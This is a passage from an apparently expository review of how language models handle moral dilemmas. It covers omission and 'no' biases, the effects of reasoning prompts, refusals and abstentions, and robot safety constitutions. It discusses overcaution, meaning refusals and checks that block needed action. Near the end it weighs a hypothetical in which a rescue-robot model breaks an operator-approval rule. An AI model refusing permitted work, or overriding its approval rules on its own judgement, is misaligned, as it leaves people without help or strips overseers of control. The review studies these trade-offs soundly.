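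These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues chose pairs they expected to be difficult. The first eight models averaged 30% on the chosen pairs but about 17% on a random sample of all usable pairs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 18% to 8%. None of the thirteen models was among the strongest available when the benchmark appeared in October 2026.

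### When "no" always means doing nothing

In every OMIT question, "no" is the answer that leaves things as they are. A program that always printed "no" would therefore score 100% for omission bias. A researcher could put two more questions to the driver to distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no".

| Default | Question | "No" means |
|---|---|---|
| The friend waits | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | Doing nothing |
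| The friend waits | Will you leave your friend waiting? | Acting |
| The friend is about to kill the deer | Will you stop your friend? | Doing nothing |
| The friend is about to kill the deer | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Acting |

A model that prefers inaction would answer "no", "yes", "no", "yes". A model that prefers the word "no" would answer "no" to all four questions. OMIT includes only the first and third questions, to which both models would answer "no".

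Models can favour "no" even when nobody is in danger. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. When Braun reworded the English questions as yes-or-no questions, every model chose "no" between 31% and 203% more often than it had chosen the matching option in the original wording. Four of the five also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant the opposite. Reluctance to cause harm is unlikely to explain this. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

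Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several of these tendencies in ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, released in 2025 and 2026. Across 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, Huang varied whether the model had to approve or oppose an action and which answer came first. In some trials, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever answer came last, but almost no tendency to reject proposals as such.

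Some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 18% on OMIT could therefore come from a tendency to answer "no". But a tendency as strong as the one Huang measured should have produced a much higher rate, so its strength probably depends a lot on the dilemmas and the instructions.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) had a pull of 0.42 towards giving an approving verdict, whatever label stood for approval, but almost no pull towards the words "yes" and "no" themselves. On a test like OMIT, in which "yes" always means acting, this preference for approval could look like a bias towards action.

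Huang also found that wording had little effect when a model clearly preferred one option and the greatest effect when it was close to undecided. If a robot relied on a language model to choose between two swimmers with nearly equal chances, the phrasing of the question could therefore settle whom it saves. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can alter a model's answers.

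### Whether reasoning helps

Lee and colleagues tried four ways of making the first eight models think before answering. The table gives the average percentages.

| Instruction | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30 | 6 | 64 |
| Reason step by step | 14 | 14 | 72 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21 | 11 | 68 |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40 | 5 | 54 |
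| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57 | 1 | 42 |

Step-by-step reasoning more than halved omission bias, but part of the improvement came from cases that switched to the opposite bias. Lee and colleagues followed up 517 cases in which a model chose inaction in both versions of a dilemma when it answered immediately. With reasoning, 270 of these became consistent, 174 stayed the same, and 73 changed to action in both versions.

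Imagining the reversed case made things worse, which seems odd because the test makes that same comparison. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has to give a tentative answer first may then use its reasoning to justify that answer. The two instructions that began with an answer did increase omission bias. However, stating a principle first did not help every model, and it raised the rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 49% to 90%.

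Reasoning also takes time that a machine may not have. The harbour robot might be able to spend a few of its 40 seconds reasoning, but a van whose brakes have failed could not. A model may also not reason even when asked to. When Huang set Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) to a low level of reasoning, it did none on 99.1% of the questions. A designer who had tested the model with reasoning would need to check that it still reasoned when controlling a robot.

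### Trolleys and committees

Language models generally choose to throw Thomson's switch, although omission bias might lead one to expect them to leave it alone. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 27 trolley problems, taken from a website where visitors vote on them. Each model answered every problem under ten moral outlooks, such as utilitarianism or loyalty to family, for a total of 3,780 decisions. In the summary of their choices, every model pulled the lever to save five people when this meant killing one instead, and also when it meant killing four.

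This does not contradict the OMIT results. Lee and colleagues looked for dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, whereas five deaths against one is a lopsided choice, and a famous one that probably appears many times in the models' training data. Omission bias seems to sway these models mainly when neither option is clearly better.

Ding and colleagues did not reverse the defaults, which makes some of their results hard to interpret. Three quarters of the website's visitors would kill a stranger to save their best friend, while all but two of the models answered "no" to pulling the lever. Those answers may reflect impartiality, or a bias toward inaction or the word "no". Every model also chose to sacrifice "yourself" to save five people, compared with 38% of visitors, but that choice is easier for a program, which has no body to lose.

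Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 by having copies of the same model discuss dilemmas in twos or threes for six rounds. Each copy then privately rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, as in the footbridge case, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great after a discussion as when a model answered alone. When the harm was indirect, as in the switch case, discussion made no clear difference. GPT-4.1's ratings changed clearly only in groups of three.

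Groups of people shift in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes them more sensitive to consequences. In the models, Keshmirian and colleagues found either less regard for moral rules or greater impartiality. A model that refuses to push the man when tested alone might therefore agree to do so in a group. A machine with two seconds to act also could not wait for six rounds of discussion.

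### Models that are free to decline

Lee and colleagues told their models not to refuse, abstain or hedge. Ding and colleagues told theirs to answer "without evasion" and turned off safety filters where they could. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a gentler method, in which researchers asked again for a choice from the list when ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet declined a dilemma. All three methods are reasonable for studying preferences, but they hide how often a model would abstain if it could.

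How a language model answers a yes-or-no moral question depends heavily on the wording. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, found that a reasoning model, o1-mini (2024), endorsed pulling the lever in the trolley problem more often than GPT-4o did. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test and found that much of the difference came from GPT-4o's failure to answer. When Himmelreich named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o refused 21% of the time and gave no clear answer another 48% of the time. When the question described the scene in full, it answered "yes" every time. Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o was reacting to a request for advice, and that researchers should not treat its failure to answer as a moral judgement.

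OpenAI's reasoning models refused more often in the footbridge case. Asked whether to push, o3-mini (2025) refused 86% of the time and o3 (2025) 55%. When the prompt described the scene, o3-mini never refused and said "yes" 71% of the time, while o3 still refused 30% of the time. Himmelreich suggests that the wording of the first question may have triggered safety refusals. GPT-4o said "yes" to the same trolley question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 but only 14% nine days later, although the model version had not changed. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters.

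Most other models rarely abstain. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports abstention rates for 12 models, released between 2024 and 2026, on questions about people's identity. Most rates were close to zero, but two small models abstained often when the researchers stated the person's identity directly. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 17% of one type of question. Gemma 2 9B (2024) abstained on 99.2% of another type, but on only 3.4% when the identity cue came in an easy puzzle.

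A model can also fail to choose without refusing. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B (2024) often replied to trolley problems by setting out a common argument and adding that there was no one right answer. The newer models Huang tested rarely did this. When Huang let them answer in their own words, 97.5% of more than 23,000 replies committed to one course of action. Two dilemmas about vets led some companies' models to refuse, so Huang left both dilemmas out of the main comparison.

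*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested a rescue dilemma in which two patients need the same kidney. People and models could choose either patient or flip a coin. The models, released in 2024 and 2025, chose the coin much less often than people did, even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it more than any other model. Replacing the coin with "I need more information" made little difference. Dickerson and colleagues count both options as indecision, but in a forced choice only the coin is certain to give somebody the kidney.

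Tuning four smaller models on human decisions made them choose the coin more often, but more than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had picked one of the options. They also missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had wanted the coin. A designer who wants a lottery for closely balanced cases would do better to write one into the software than to rely on the model to choose it.

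Some dilemmas allow more than two responses. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to 307 dilemmas, about half of them ones that an AI system itself might face. People chose one of the added options about 60% of the time. Fifteen models from 2024 to 2026 did so 41% of the time when people had written the options and 82% when GPT-5 had, though the two sets covered different dilemmas. People and models may therefore pick one of two bad options only because the question offers no others. But the added options were rarely popular in dilemmas about safety, where someone was asking for advice. A compromise can also be useless in a rescue, since a robot that stopped halfway between two swimmers would save neither.

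### Language models in charge of robots

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) begins with Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround". A robot called Speedy has orders to fetch fuel, but going near the fuel would endanger it. Unable to settle the conflict between the law to obey orders and the law to protect itself, Speedy runs in circles, much as Winfield's robot did. It stops only when a human deliberately walks into danger, because saving a human outranks everything else.

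Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a robot a "constitution", a list of safety rules in ordinary language. A model that can read text and pictures, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024), checks each instruction against the list. For example, if the instruction is to leave a kitchen with the stove on, the model should reject it and suggest turning off the stove first. With the best constitution, the models' answers matched people's judgements 84.3% of the time.

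This sort of check works well when refusing is safe. In a forced choice, it could become an unintended rule against acting. If a robot stands beside Thomson's switch and the model rejects any instruction that would injure someone, the model will reject the instruction to turn the trolley, and five people will die. The check would also need to account for the harm that follows from rejecting an instruction.

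The studies described here measured what models answer, but none reported whether a model controlling a robot could choose before a deadline. A useful experiment would have a model control the harbour robot under a time limit and record how often the robot reached someone in time. Researchers could then distinguish a model that chose to do nothing from one that had not finished writing out its reasoning before both swimmers went under.

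### Two developers' rules on refusing

Developers have begun to publish rules on when a model should decline. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that an unhelpful refusal has real drawbacks and isn't automatically safe. It also contains a few absolute prohibitions, which restrict only what Claude itself does. Refusing always satisfies them, so they can't produce the deadlock of Asimov's First Law, but they also never require a rescue. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, from September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

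Suppose a language model controls the harbour's rescue robots, and its rules forbid sending one beyond the harbour wall without an operator's approval. Someone is drowning just outside the wall, and the operator does not answer. Under Microsoft's draft, the model has to keep the robot inside, and the swimmer drowns. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model has to treat that death as a reason not to wait, but this would not clearly permit it to break the rule, because the constitution also gives very high priority to human oversight. The model should at least try to reach someone else who could approve the rescue.

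The two documents' guidance would differ more if the rule were unclear, for example if the swimmer were drifting along the line of the wall. A model that weighs the harm of refusing has a reason to read the rule narrowly and send the robot, while one that has learned above all not to work around rules may hold back. If both swimmers are inside the harbour, sending the robot to either one breaks no rule, so neither document gives the model a reason to leave them there.

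Microsoft's position is easier to defend than it looks in the drowning case. A model that broke rules whenever it believed a life was at stake would sometimes be mistaken, and anyone could manipulate it by inventing an emergency. The same model might also be running thousands of machines. But the people who write the rules know that operators sometimes fail to answer. They could let a robot cross the wall if someone is drowning and no operator has replied within five seconds. The model could then save the swimmer without breaking a rule.
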